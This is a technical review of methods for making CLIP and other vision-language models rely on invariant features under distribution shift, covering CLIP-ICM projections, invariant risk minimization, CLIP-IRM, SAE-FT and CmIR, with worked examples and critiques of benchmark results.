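Let z = (z_inv, z_var) be the true factors behind an image x. The argument first assumes that different factors always produce different images, so that an ideal encoder could recover z from x. It then assumes that CLIP agrees with this ideal encoder about the relative probabilities of enough pairs of captions. For a pair t_a and t_b, taking logarithms of the probability ratios gives

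(f_T(t_a) − f_T(t_b))ᵀ f_I(x) = (f*_T(t_a) − f*_T(t_b))ᵀ z,

where f_I and f_T are CLIP's encoders and f*_T is the ideal text encoder. Each pair of captions gives one linear equation. With D coordinates in the embedding, D suitable equations determine f_I(x) completely, and the solution has the form

f_I(x) = A z

for some invertible matrix A. The formal condition requires D + 1 distinct pairs of captions. Distinct pairs are not quite enough, because the proof also needs D of the differences between captions to be linearly independent under both text encoders.

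If the result holds, every CLIP coordinate can mix shape, lighting and everything else, so a change of lighting can shift all the coordinates at once. But a linear map, A⁻¹, can undo the mixing. The rows of A⁻¹ that compute the invariant factors form a matrix A_inv, with z_inv = A_inv f_I(x).

Nobody can observe A or z, so a further assumption is necessary: that someone can produce pairs of images with the same invariant factors. For such a pair,

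A_inv (f_I(x₁) − f_I(x₂)) = 0.

Edited pairs therefore reveal directions that the map must ignore. They reveal all of them only if the edits change every variant factor, because a factor that never changes doesn't contribute to the differences.

### The three stages

Song and colleagues first collect the pairs. For images, they apply one randomly chosen edit to each photograph, such as changing its colours, turning it grey, blurring it or rotating it. For text, GPT-4o describes the image and then rewrites the description. It is instructed to keep the features that identify the class in any environment and to replace others, such as texture, background and lighting. In one example, a painted dog keeps its spots while the brown background becomes sky blue and the oil paint becomes digital art. The researchers also pair each image with the rewritten caption and each original caption with the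 edited image. Collecting the text edits cost $162.79.

In the second stage, let the columns of Z be the original embeddings and those of Z′ the edited ones. The method looks for a matrix U, whose r columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, that minimises

‖Z − UUᵀZ‖² + λ‖Uᵀ(Z − Z′)‖².

The first term measures how much of the embeddings the projection loses, and the second how far the edits still move them after projection. Without the first term, the method could choose directions in which the embeddings hardly vary at all. Since ‖Z‖² is fixed, the solution consists of the r eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of

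ZZᵀ − λ(Z − Z′)(Z − Z′)ᵀ.

A direction scores well if the embeddings spread out along it but the edits do not move them along it. For large datasets, one can find U by gradient descent instead.

In the third stage, the model projects both the image embedding z and the class embedding t_c, then picks the class with the highest cos(Uᵀz, Uᵀt_c). This works even for classes that were absent from the training data. If the classes are fixed, the analyst can instead train a linear classifier on Uᵀz. Only the subspace as a whole is meaningful, because rotating the columns of U within it doesn't change the objective.

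### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, z₁ and z₂, and brightening a photograph adds (2, 1) to them. The projection has to keep the direction perpendicular to this change. That direction is (1, −2), because 2 · 1 + 1 · (−2) = 0. If we don't scale it to length 1, the projected score is z₁ − 2z₂.

| Photograph | Embedding | Score after projection |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | (3, 1) | 1 |
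| Cow, brightened | (5, 2) | 1 |
| Horse | (1, 3) | −5 |
| Horse, brightened | (3, 4) | −5 |
| Brown bear | (0, 2) | −4 |
| Polar bear | (4, 4) | −4 |

The projection preserves almost all of the difference between cow and horse, (2, −2), and a threshold at −2 separates the two in any light. The difference between the two bears, (4, 2), is larger, but the projection removes it completely because it equals exactly two steps of brightening. No linear map that is invariant to lighting can separate these bears, even though the original embedding could when the lighting did not vary much.

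The method finds this projection only if λ is large enough. Suppose that across a collection, the embeddings have a mean square of 6 along the lighting direction and 2 along (1, −2), with no correlation between the two, and that each edit adds or subtracts (2, 1), which has squared length 5. The eigenvalues per image are then 6 − 5λ for lighting and 2 for the other direction. The method keeps lighting when λ = 0 and switches to (1, −2) only when λ exceeds 0.8. With λ = 10, the eigenvalues are −44 and 2. The published pseudocode refers to the highest singular vectors, but the singular values are the absolute values of these eigenvalues, 44 and 2, so a literal implementation would select lighting.

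*SPACE* (2026) also splits CLIP embeddings, projecting them onto a semantic subspace and treating the remainder as domain information. The bear example shows that the remainder can also contain class information. For a related reason, *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) enforces invariance only in CLIP's classifier, since enforcing it on the entire model can erase fine-grained features learned in pretraining.

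### When the projected classifier has lower risk

Song and colleagues define OOD risk as the error rate in the worst environment. Their theorem is that a predictor using only z_inv has a lower OOD risk than one using both kinds of factors, provided that the mutual information between z_inv and z (how much one reveals about the other) exceeds some constant c. Intuitively, a projection that keeps enough information performs nearly as well as the full embedding in training and doesn't get worse elsewhere. This is why the objective includes its first term.

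The condition is hard to use because the theorem gives no value for c. It also concerns information about the embedding rather than the label. A projection can preserve most of an embedding and still lose the one direction that separates two kinds of bear.

The proof also has a gap, because it requires a lower bound, dependent on the shift, on how much the ordinary predictor's error rises in a new environment, and the inequality it uses gives only an upper bound. Suppose the outline of an animal gives the right class 80% of the time everywhere, while the background gives it 90% of the time in training and 85% in the worst environment. A classifier that follows the background has an OOD risk of 15%, compared with 20% for one that follows the outline. The projection lowers the worst-case risk only if the variant cues are misleading enough in some environment, and the theorem would need to assume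 this.

### Results in new domains

On Terra Incognita, the projection improved the linear classifier at every omitted location. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using both image and text edits:

| Location | Trained elsewhere, full embedding | Trained elsewhere, projected | Trained at the location, full embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| L100 | 73.6 | 79.8 | 90.9 |
| L38 | 58.3 | 61.5 | 86.3 |
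| L43 | 61.0 | 66.9 | 76.0 |
| L46 | 47.8 | 57.9 | 78.9 |
| Average | 60.2 | 66.5 | 83.0 |

The projection closed a little over a quarter of the gap. It may be impossible to close the whole gap by removing features, because a classifier trained at a location can also learn which species are common there.

The projection helped most with species left out of training. Matching projected images to projected class names was 50.2% accurate on these species, about twice the accuracy of the fine-tuned encoder. On the species used for fine-tuning, the fine-tuned encoder was more accurate, at 63.6% compared with 56.6% for the projection.

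Song and colleagues took five datasets, including Terra Incognita, VLCS and Office-Home, from DomainBed, a benchmark that omits one domain at a time from training. VLCS combines photographs from four older collections, and Office-Home shows 65 classes as art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. The strongest baseline, CLIPood, fine-tunes the image encoder.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
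|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 96.1 | 82.4 | 81.7 | 34.2 | 56.8 | 70.2 |
| Linear classifier | 96.4 | 78.7 | 81.9 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 74.4 |
| CLIPood | 97.3 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 60.4 | 63.5 | 78.6 |
| CLIP-ICM, zero-shot | 97.7 | 86.2 | 84.6 | 52.5 | 61.1 | 76.4 |
| CLIP-ICM, linear classifier | 97.8 | 86.6 | 84.6 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 80.1 |

Two Office-Home figures in the table differ from those in the paper's main comparison. The paper lists 71.5% for zero-shot CLIP, which is the result for a smaller model, and 87.1% for the projected linear classifier, although its four domain results average 84.6%. The table uses the detailed results and averages recalculated from them. CLIP-ICM still has the best overall average after these corrections, but its lead falls from 2.0 points to 1.5, and CLIPood is better on Office-Home.

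The projection raised zero-shot accuracy by 18 points on Terra Incognita, compared with 2 to 4 points on the other four datasets. Image edits alone reached 49.9%, so most of the 18-point gain does not depend on the text edits.

The advantage was smaller after training on ImageNet. Averaged over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, CLIP-ICM scored 61.4%, CLIPood 60.4% and zero-shot CLIP 57.2%. With text edits alone, accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 47.8% to 46.8%. iWildCam is a larger collection with 182 species. There, the projection raised a linear classifier's average F1 score from 41.4 to 46.1 at new locations and from 54.6 to 57.1 at familiar ones. The gap between new and familiar locations narrowed only from 13.2 to 11.0 points.

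### What produces the improvement

To test whether the edited images helped simply as extra training data, Song and colleagues trained an ordinary linear classifier on them without the projection. Its average accuracy on the DomainBed datasets rose only from 74.4% to 74.9%, whereas the projection estimated from the same edits raised it to about 79%.

This comparison doesn't show that using the edits identifies the right directions. Any linear classifier on Uᵀz is also a linear classifier on z, so the projection can help only by ruling out certain weights, which can reduce overfitting whichever directions the method removes. A projection with the same r but λ = 0, which doesn't use the edits, would test whether the edits help, but the ablation of λ covers only values from 10 to a million.

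On VLCS, where the embedding has 512 coordinates, accuracy rose with r, the number of dimensions in the subspace, then levelled off and declined. It was highest when r was around 300 to 350. An analyst facing a new environment has to choose r without seeing such test results.

Using more than one edit of each kind per image added little. On LabelMe, one of the VLCS domains, zero-shot accuracy was 70.1% without the projection, 73.6% with one text edit per image, 74.7% with one image edit, 75.6% with one of each and 75.8% with three of each. Excluding rotation, every image edit used alone and every combination of two improved on the unmodified model, with accuracies between 71.4% and 74.4%. Since such different edits all helped, the exact choice of edits may matter less than the theory suggests, or part of the gain may come from reducing the dimension.

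### A stable value is not a stable relation

The image edits show only that the projected embedding is stable under the chosen changes. Estimating U from these edits uses no labels, so it cannot test whether P(Y | Uᵀz) is the same in every environment.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, work out what follows from a stable value. They call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to an attribute W, such as lighting, if its output for an image would have been the same with any other value of W. If the label causes the image, as in the graph of Song and colleagues, such a predictor satisfies

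f(X) ⟂ W | Y.

Within each class, the output is then independent of the lighting. If the image causes the label, and W and Y are related only through a common cause, the condition is f(X) ⟂ W instead. The conclusion we can draw from the same edits therefore depends on the causal direction.

A stable P(Y | f(X)) requires further assumptions. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best counterfactually invariant predictor in training is also the best one in a new domain, but only if the class frequencies stay the same and the domains differ only in how W and Y are associated. In Terra Incognita, the mix of species varies between cameras, so even a perfect projection could have an unstable relation to the label.

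The more basic problem is that the projection can keep a cue that the edits never change. We can add a third coordinate to the two-dimensional example to record grass. It is uncorrelated with the other two, has a mean square of 1, and is unaffected by lighting edits. With λ = 10, the eigenvalues are −44 for lighting, 2 for (1, −2, 0) and 1 for grass, so a projection with r = 2 keeps the grass coordinate. Cows may make up 90% of the animals on grass at one location and 70% at another, but the objective does not measure this difference. None of the image edits in CLIP-ICM replaces the background. The text edits do, but GPT-4o determines what counts as background, and the edits help only if changing the caption moves the embedding in the same direction as a real change of scenery would.

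Testing for conditional independence cannot replace testing on edited pairs either. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) shows that a predictor can pass a conditional independence test and still respond to edits of individual inputs. An analyst who needs both conditional independence and invariance to edits has to test the projected features on labelled data from several environments as well as on edited pairs.

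### Edits that change the class

If an edit alters the class content, the method learns to ignore part of what identifies the class. For example, turning a photograph grey removes the colour difference between a ripe tomato and an unripe one, and rotating a 6 can make it a 9.

A small share of bad edits can make the projection keep the wrong feature. In the three-coordinate example, suppose one edit in ten also randomly adds or subtracts (1, −2, 0) because the software damages the outline of the animal. This contributes 0.1 · 5 = 0.5 to the average squared shift along that direction. With λ = 10, the direction's eigenvalue falls from 2 to −3, while the eigenvalue for grass stays at 1. A projection with r = 1 would then keep the grass and discard the shape.

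*Environment-Invariant Subspace Learning for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) has an explicit rule against this. An edit may change properties such as lighting, colour or blur, but it must preserve the person's identity, the source of the forgery and the label "real" or "fake". The method builds on CLIP-ICM and learns a projection while fine-tuning CLIP to recognise manipulated faces. In the paper's motivating test, a fine-tuned CLIP detector's area under the ROC curve fell from 0.98 on unedited images to 0.817 when only the face was edited and 0.734 when only the background was edited. The second drop is clearer evidence of a spurious cue, because the face was unchanged.

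An edit can preserve an image's label but remove the evidence for it. For example, blurring a fake image may remove the fine traces that show it is fake. Chen and colleagues choose edits that they expect to leave these traces intact. If the edits do damage them, training on the pairs will make the detector ignore features it needs.

### If the mixture is not linear

Song and colleagues cite CLIP's strong performance as a sign that it meets the condition for a linear mixture, but good predictions are weak evidence for this. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) covers models that, like CLIP, compute probabilities from products of two embeddings. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities and their embeddings are varied enough, a linear map connects their representations. But Nielsen and colleagues also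 prove that two models can give almost identical probabilities without any linear map between their embeddings. Their example rearranges the clusters of inputs together with their class vectors. When the class vectors are long, both models are nearly certain of the same answers, so the rearrangement barely affects the probabilities.

They also found substantially different representations in real image classifiers with similar accuracy. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations. This gives some hope for large models like CLIP but does not establish that CLIP's mixture is linear.

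*Causal Disentanglement and Cross-Modal Alignment for Enhanced Few-Shot Learning* (2025) also assumes a linear mixture, specifically a rotation or reflection plus a constant. It separates the factors with independent component analysis, which finds directions with strongly non-Gaussian values. This requires no edits, but the factors must be independent and at most one can be Gaussian. The method would also fail if the mixture were nonlinear, and independence alone does not identify which factors are invariant.

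With a nonlinear mixture, the same edit can move different images in different directions. In the two-dimensional example, suppose brightening adds (2, 1) to cows but (1, 2) to horses. The projection onto (1, −2) still gives cows a constant score, but each step of darkening raises a horse's score by 3. Two steps move the horse at (1, 3) to (−1, −1), where its score is 1, the same as the cow's. Removing both edit directions would leave nothing to classify with, because together they span the whole plane.

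A real embedding has enough dimensions that more directions can be removed, but removing each one may also remove class information. An analyst can test the projection by estimating U on some of the edited pairs and measuring, for each class, how far the other pairs still move after projection. A large remaining shift in one class means that a single linear projection does not fit all the classes.

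## Training a vision-language model to rely on invariant features

A projection can only keep or discard directions that the frozen encoder already provides, so it could not ignore the lighting and still tell the two bears apart. Training the encoder can give fur colour and lighting separate directions and teach the model details it never learned. On iWildCam's wildlife photographs, CLIP without further training has an average F1 score of 11.0 at new camera locations. Ordinary fine-tuning raises this to 35.6 (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*).

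However, ordinary fine-tuning does not specifically favour invariant features. In the same comparison, fine-tuning on ImageNet raised accuracy on that dataset from 68.3% to 81.3%, but average accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R fell from 59.5% to 59.1%.

### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, changes the training objective itself. It divides a model into a representation Φ, which turns an image into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Let R^e(w ∘ Φ) be the average loss of the whole model in environment e. Training then solves a problem with two levels:

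min over Φ and w of Σ_e R^e(w ∘ Φ),

subject to w ∈ argmin over w̄ of R^e(w̄ ∘ Φ) for every training environment e.

The inner level holds the representation fixed and finds the best classifiers for each environment separately. The shared classifier w must be among the best in every environment. In the coloured digits example, a representation of shape meets this requirement, but a representation of colour does not. A representation that is always zero meets it too, which is why the outer level also minimises the loss.

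This problem is hard to solve, because every change to Φ requires finding the best classifiers again. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a simpler version, IRMv1:

min over Φ of Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_{w | w = 1.0} R^e(w · Φ)‖² ].

Here Φ is the entire predictor and outputs a score, while w is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies the score. The gradient measures how the loss in environment e would change if w were slightly larger or smaller. If the gradient is zero, making predictions slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in that environment. The weight λ sets how much the gradient penalty counts relative to accuracy.

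The distance between w and the best classifier in each environment would work poorly as a penalty. As Φ shrinks a spurious feature towards zero, the best classifier gives that feature an ever larger weight, so the distance grows without limit just before the correct solution, where the feature disappears. Keeping w at 1 also prevents the model from lowering the penalty by shrinking Φ and enlarging w, which would not change any prediction.

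In the coloured-digits example, whether IRMv1 favours shape over colour depends on λ. Suppose a classifier assigns 85% probability to the label indicated by colour, the average of the two environments. Its gradients are +0.087 and −0.087, because lower confidence would reduce the loss in one environment and higher confidence would reduce it in the other. Its penalty is 0.015 and its total prediction loss is 0.85. A classifier that assigns 75% probability to the label indicated by shape has no penalty but a loss of 1.12. The IRMv1 objective is therefore lower for shape than for this colour rule only if λ is above about 19. Training accuracy can't be used to choose λ, because it is higher for the colour rule.

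### How many environments the linear case needs

For a linear predictor v, Arjovsky and colleagues show that the invariance condition is vᵀ∇R^e(v) = 0 in every environment. Each environment therefore contributes one equation. Their regression example, with a cause X₁ and an effect X₂ of the outcome, has two unknown weights, a and b. If s is the variance of X₁ and of the noise in Y, the equation is

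s · (a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0.

With one environment, a curve of weights satisfies this equation, including the ordinary regression on both variables. With two environments that have different values of s, b must be 0 and a must be 0 or 1, so the only useful solution is to predict from the cause alone.

Two environments are no longer enough if there are two spurious cues. Let Y be +1 for cows and −1 for camels, with both equally common. A grass feature equals g · Y plus noise, and a brightness feature equals b · Y plus noise. The noises are independent normal variables with variance 1.

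| Environment | g | b | Sum of the two features |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 3Y + noise |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 3Y + noise |
| New | −1 | −1 | −2Y + noise |

The individual features are unstable, but their sum has exactly the same relation to the label in both training environments and identifies the animal correctly 98% of the time. IRM would select this sum over an outline that is right 80% of the time. In the new environment, the sum is right only 8% of the time.

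Adding the third environment to the training data would expose the problem. In general, with k independent spurious features of this kind, ruling out every combination of them that looks stable usually takes at least k + 1 environments. Nobody knows how many spurious directions CLIP's 768-dimensional embedding contains, but PACS, for example, provides only three training domains when one is held out for testing.

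### Why nonlinear models can still fail

A linear model gives grass the same weight in every image, while a deep network can apply different rules to different images. If the grass feature is always below 5 in training and above 8 in a new country, a network could use the outline when the grass value is below 6 and the grass when it is above 6. On the training data, this network would have the same loss and penalty as one that always uses the outline, so changing λ can't favor either one. Adding training environments helps only if they cover the new range of grass values.

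A network can even rely on a spurious cue within the training range if it can recognise the environment. Wildlife cameras don't move, so a photograph's background reveals its location. The network could then treat grass as 80% reliable at one location and 90% reliable at another. Its confidence would be right at both, so the IRMv1 gradients would be zero. The original two-level constraint also allows this, because it compares environments only where the same value of Φ(x) occurs in more than one of them. The coloured digits don't have this problem because an individual digit doesn't show which set it came from.

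### CLIP-IRM: separating class words from context words

IRM requires an environment label for every example, which CLIP's training data lacks. In *A Causal Marriage between VLM and IRM from Understanding to Reasoning*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use the words in the captions instead. In "an oil painting of a dog in a forest", "dog" is a class token, and "oil painting" and "forest" are context tokens that describe the environment.

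Their theory builds on an alignment theorem from Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*. It assumes that smooth, invertible functions generate images and words from hidden factors. With unlimited training pairs, CLIP's best encoders then recover the factors that an image and its caption share. CLIP-IRM adds three conditions:

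- The class words used for classification are the same as the classes in the IRM problem.
- The context words contain no class names.
- The shared factors divide into class factors and environment factors, and the context words depend only on the latter.

Let f and g be the image and text encoders, x an image, T its caption and T′ the caption without context words. The constrained problem is

min over f and g of E‖f(x) − g(T′)‖ − H(f(x)) − H(g(T′)),

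where f and g must also minimise the same expression with T in place of T′. The entropy terms H reward encoders for spreading their outputs out, so that they don't map everything to one point. Chen and colleagues claim that this problem is equivalent to IRM.

The method adds a stage called mid-training between CLIP's original training and its use on a task. Llama 3, a language model, takes captions from LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned web images, and extracts one object and one background or style from each. Each training step combines two contrastive losses, one on the original captions and one on captions without the background or style words. Images of the same class can also swap captions.

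### What the claimed equivalence needs

The hardest condition to check is that the shared factors divide cleanly. As evidence for this, Chen and colleagues cite a study of which embedding channels matter for familiar and new classes. The study is about transfer between classes, so it doesn't show that class information is separate from environment information.

The two parts of the problem also conflict for ordinary words. According to the alignment theorem, the best image encoder recovers all the shared factors, including style, so a photograph and a painting of a dog have different embeddings. Without the context words, both captions read "a dog", and one text embedding can't exactly match both image embeddings. The theory avoids this conflict only by treating each word as a continuous vector that an invertible function generates from the shared factors. The vector for "dog" would then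 have to encode whether the picture is a painting.

The proof also assumes that the best encoders have zero classification loss in every environment, which makes the same classifier optimal in all of them. No predictor can reach zero loss in the coloured digits example, because even shape predicts the wrong label 25% of the time.

The training loss doesn't compare environments. If 90% of cow pictures show a pasture, deleting "in a pasture" from their captions doesn't change the pictures, so grass still helps to match a picture to "a cow". It may even help more, because no other word in the caption now describes the grass. Swapping captions among cow pictures leaves this correlation intact. Weakening it would require batches in which cows and other animals appear on grass equally often. Deleting context words is therefore closer to ordinary classification on pooled data than to IRM.

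### Results of CLIP-IRM

With a ViT-L/14 image encoder, CLIP-IRM averaged 88.0% accuracy on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, DomainNet and NICO++, a collection of objects in varied contexts. The original CLIP averaged 84.4%. That figure is recalculated from its five results because the paper's printed average of 83.4% doesn't match them. More than half of the gain came from VLCS, where accuracy rose from 73.4% to 83.3%.

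An ablation gives a better idea of where the improvement comes from. It starts from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, then adds training on class names, and finally adds the mixing of pairs from different environments:

| Benchmark | OpenCLIP (%) | With class names (%) | With class names and environments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 98.1 | 97.8 | 98.6 |
| VLCS | 75.1 | 81.1 | 83.3 |
| Office-Home | 86.3 | 88.1 | 88.3 |
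| NICO++ | 87.6 | 87.8 | 91.8 |
| DomainNet | 75.9 | 77.4 | 78.1 |
| Average | 84.6 | 86.4 | 88.0 |

Class names account for slightly more than half of the average gain. The environment information matters most on NICO++, where it adds 4 points.

The training used some information about these benchmarks, even though the evaluation is called "zero-shot". Chen and colleagues started the list of context words with the benchmarks' own domain names, such as "clipart", "infograph" and "quickdraw", and kept class words that resembled the benchmarks' class names. This required no benchmark images, but the researchers did have to know which kinds of shift the test would contain.

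The mid-trained model is also meant to be a better starting point for prompt tuning, which adapts a few input vectors to a task using a small number of examples. When the researchers tuned on ImageNet and tested on ten other datasets, average accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points with all five tuning methods. On new classes within the same datasets, the averages improved for only three of the five methods, although the researchers report gains for all five in the text.

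### Alignment scores as rewards for reasoning

Chen and colleagues also use the encoders to train a generative model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on mathematical problems with diagrams. For this purpose, they mid-train CLIP on such problems, with class words like "triangle" and "radius" and context words like "scanned" and "watermark". As the generative model writes out its reasoning, the text encoder reads a window of 64 tokens, which moves forward 8 tokens at a time. The main part of the reward for each window is

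r = alignment of the window with the image − α · overlap with the context words.

Another term rewards a match between the text and a particular part of the diagram. The total reward also includes the correctness and format of the answer. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, trains the model to increase this total.

| Training | Geometry3K accuracy (%) | Average on other benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
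| None | 39.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 51.4 | 57.2 |
| GRPO with CLIP-IRM reward | 52.7 | 58.8 |
| Same reward, encoders mid-trained without deleting context words | 50.5 | 52.9 |
| Same reward, coarser list of class words | 46.8 | 48.7 |

The full reward added 1.6 points on the other benchmarks. Both simplified versions did worse there than the model without this training, so the benefit depends heavily on the word lists. The reward measures whether a piece of text fits the diagram, not whether the reasoning leads to correct answers equally often in different environments, so any IRM guarantee would have to come from the disputed equivalence.

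### Aligned encoders can still ignore composition

The 2025 token-level analysis shows a separate limit of alignment. CLIP may confuse "a bulb in the grass" with "grass in a bulb" because it recognises the concepts but not how they relate. Chen and colleagues consider three ways to turn a correct caption into a wrong one: swapping two concepts, replacing one, or adding one. For each, they prove that some text encoder aligns perfectly with the image encoder in training but can't tell the correct caption from the wrong one.

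For example, suppose a training set has many pictures of bulbs in grass but none of grass in a bulb. A text encoder that ignores word order can match every training pair as well as one that uses it. The theorems show that such encoders exist, though not that training always finds them, so a low contrastive loss is no evidence that a model represents composition.

Class-level invariance doesn't fix this. A model could recognise cows and horses against any background and still fail to identify which animal is behind the other. The same weakness could affect the reasoning rewards. If the text encoder ignores word order, "the radius is twice the side" and "the side is twice the radius" receive the same alignment score, although at most one is true of the diagram.

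### SAE-FT: limiting which features change

Morelli and colleagues designed SAE-FT to keep fine-tuning from overwriting the features that CLIP already has. The method uses no information about environments. They first train a sparse autoencoder on the original image encoder, then freeze the autoencoder. When they applied this autoencoder to a model after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, only 19% of the originally active latents were still active, and the reconstruction error was larger than the total variance of the embeddings.

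Let Δr be the change in an image's embedding during fine-tuning and Δs the change in its sparse code. SAE-FT adds two penalties to the classification loss:

λ_resid · ‖Δr − W_dec Δs‖² + λ_add · (1/p) · Σ_j (1 − m_j) · |s_j|.

The first penalises changes that the autoencoder's dictionary can't express. In the second, p is the number of latents, s_j is the activation of latent j after fine-tuning, and m_j is 1 if the latent was active for the same image in the original model and 0 otherwise. The second therefore penalises only newly active latents. This also discourages removing latents, because the autoencoder always keeps the same number active and one can be removed only if another is added. Existing latents can still become stronger or weaker. In one example, the model's answer changed from "schooner" to "pirate ship" because a latent for pirate ships became stronger, while the latent for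 schooners stayed active.

The table compares SAE-FT with WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, and with a simple penalty on ‖Δr‖², which needs no autoencoder. The last two columns show the F1 score on iWildCam images from new locations and the worst-group accuracy on shifted FMoW satellite images.

| Method | ImageNet (%) | Four ImageNet variants (%) | iWildCam | FMoW (%) |
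|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3 | 59.5 | 11.0 | 18.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 35.6 | 40.2 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 64.4 | 33.1 | 42.1 |
| Simple penalty | 82.8 | 64.5 | 34.7 | 42.8 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | 38.1 | 42.8 |

The simple penalty achieved nearly all of SAE-FT's improvement on the ImageNet variants and matched it on FMoW. SAE-FT had a clearer lead on iWildCam, where the original model is weak and needs to change more, but its score varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.6. SAE-FT also kept 78% of the active latents on ImageNet, compared with 67% for the simple penalty, so its changes are easier to interpret.

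SAE-FT can preserve features that aren't invariant. If the original CLIP activates a grass latent for an image of a cow in a pasture, m_j is 1 for that latent, and SAE-FT lets the model strengthen it without a penalty. When most cows in the fine-tuning data stand on grass, the classification loss encourages the model to strengthen it. The good results under distribution shift show that CLIP's original features are useful in many settings, but SAE-FT never compares how those features relate to the label across environments.

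### CmIR: splitting each modality

CmIR, by Mai and Han (2026), in *Learning Invariant Modality Representation for Robust Multimodal Learning*, predicts sentiment, humour or sarcasm from text, sound and video. It splits the representation of each of these modalities into an invariant part, which it uses for prediction, and a spurious part, which is supposed to absorb whatever depends on the environment. The training loss is

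L = L_pred + Σ_m (λ₁ · R_inv + λ₂ · R_dec + λ₃ · R_rec),

where m runs over the modalities. R_inv keeps the invariant part the same across environments, R_dec discourages correlation between the two parts, and R_rec requires the two parts together to reconstruct the original features.

Mai and Han create the environments artificially by adding different amounts of random noise to the features. R_inv measures how far the invariant part moves, so it enforces a stable value under noise but does not ensure that the invariant part has a stable relation to the label.

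On a shifted version of CMU-MOSI, a collection of videos in which people give opinions, CmIR distinguished positive from negative opinions with 84.4% accuracy, compared with 82.1% for the best earlier method. On a seven-point sentiment scale, it scored 48.5%, compared with 42.9%. The ablation used the standard version of the dataset, where the full method's accuracy on the positive-negative task was 89.6%. Accuracy fell to 86.7% without the invariance term (R_inv), 86.9% without the term that separates the two parts (R_dec) and 88.1% without R_rec. The invariance term therefore helped about as much as the separation term, but the ablation doesn't show which of them helps under shift.

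In the paper's motivating example, a model may learn that smiling speakers give positive opinions, then misjudge someone who smiles while criticising a film. Adding noise to the video features doesn't change how often smiles accompany positive opinions, so the features the model treats as invariant can still include smiling. Mai and Han acknowledge that simulated environments may not capture real shifts, and suggest using data from several real environments. For example, if the environments were groups of speakers who differ in how often they smile while criticising, training could compare how well a smile predicts a positive opinion in each group.

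## Checking a selection by intervention and in unseen environments

A non-causal cue passes the invariance test if its link to the label is the same in every group of speakers, so comparing the groups would not expose it.

### Stable relations that are not causal

A hidden common cause can produce such a relation. Suppose every hospital in a study uses a portable X-ray machine for intensive-care patients and a fixed machine for everyone else, and only the portable machine prints a marker in the corner of its images. In each hospital, 40% of intensive-care patients and 10% of other patients have pneumonia, so an image with the marker shows pneumonia with probability 0.4 everywhere. If the share of intensive-care patients differs between hospitals, ICP rejects the empty set and returns the marker as a cause. Its guarantee does not cover this case, because intensive care influences both the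 marker and the label. In a new hospital that uses portable machines for everyone and has a fifth of its patients in intensive care, the probability of pneumonia given the marker falls to 0.16.

Equipment can have the same effect. Some wildlife cameras switch to infrared at night and produce grey images. If raccoons mostly come out at night, a grey image is evidence of a raccoon at every location. Adding locations with the same camera model won't change this relation, but switching to a camera with a white flash will.

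A fixed annotation habit is harder to detect. If annotators label every blurred dog-like animal "coyote", blur is a cause of the recorded label but not of the species. A model that relies on blur will still appear accurate at a new location if the same people label the photographs there. A second source of labels, such as genetic samples, is needed to reveal the habit.

Dittrich and Kinne (2025) argue in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency* that relying on unstable correlations becomes a greater disadvantage as environments become more varied, which favours stable features. These features match causal mechanisms only if the environments include many interventions and the causal structure is roughly modular, so that one mechanism can change without the others. The argument is theoretical, but the X-ray example shows why the first condition matters, because nobody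 in that study changed the rule for choosing a machine.

### Removing a feature in each environment

Whether the model uses a feature is a separate question, which an experimenter can answer by ablation:

1. In each environment, collect images of one class and record the model's score for that class.
2. Set the selected latent to zero, run the later layers again and record the new score.
3. Do the same for random latents that are active about as often and add about as much to the activations.
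4. Compare the average drops within each environment.

The random latents have to be active about as often as the selected one, because removing a rarely active latent changes almost nothing. A common latent would usually produce a larger drop than rare ones even if there were nothing else special about it. If a selected latent is no different from 99 matched latents, it has only a 1% chance of producing the largest drop.

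The following results are invented:

| Ablated feature | Drop in "cow" score, environment 1 | Drop in "cow" score, environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Latent B | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Matched random latents, average | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If these scores are the ones CLIP exponentiates and the other classes' scores don't change, a drop of 2.0 divides the odds of "cow" against any other class by about 7.4. The model therefore relies heavily on latent A in both environments. It relies on latent B in the first environment, but removing B has no more effect than removing a random latent in the second environment.

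The averages don't show why B loses its effect. Removing B may lower the score by 3.0 in every image where it was active, but B may be active in half the images in the first environment and only one in 30 in the second. The model then uses B the same way in both environments, and only the images differ. Alternatively, B may be active in half the images in both environments, but a later layer may respond to it only in combination with something that the second environment lacks. Averaging over only the images where B is active gives a drop of 3.0 in both environments in the first case, and drops of 3.0 and 0.2 in the second.

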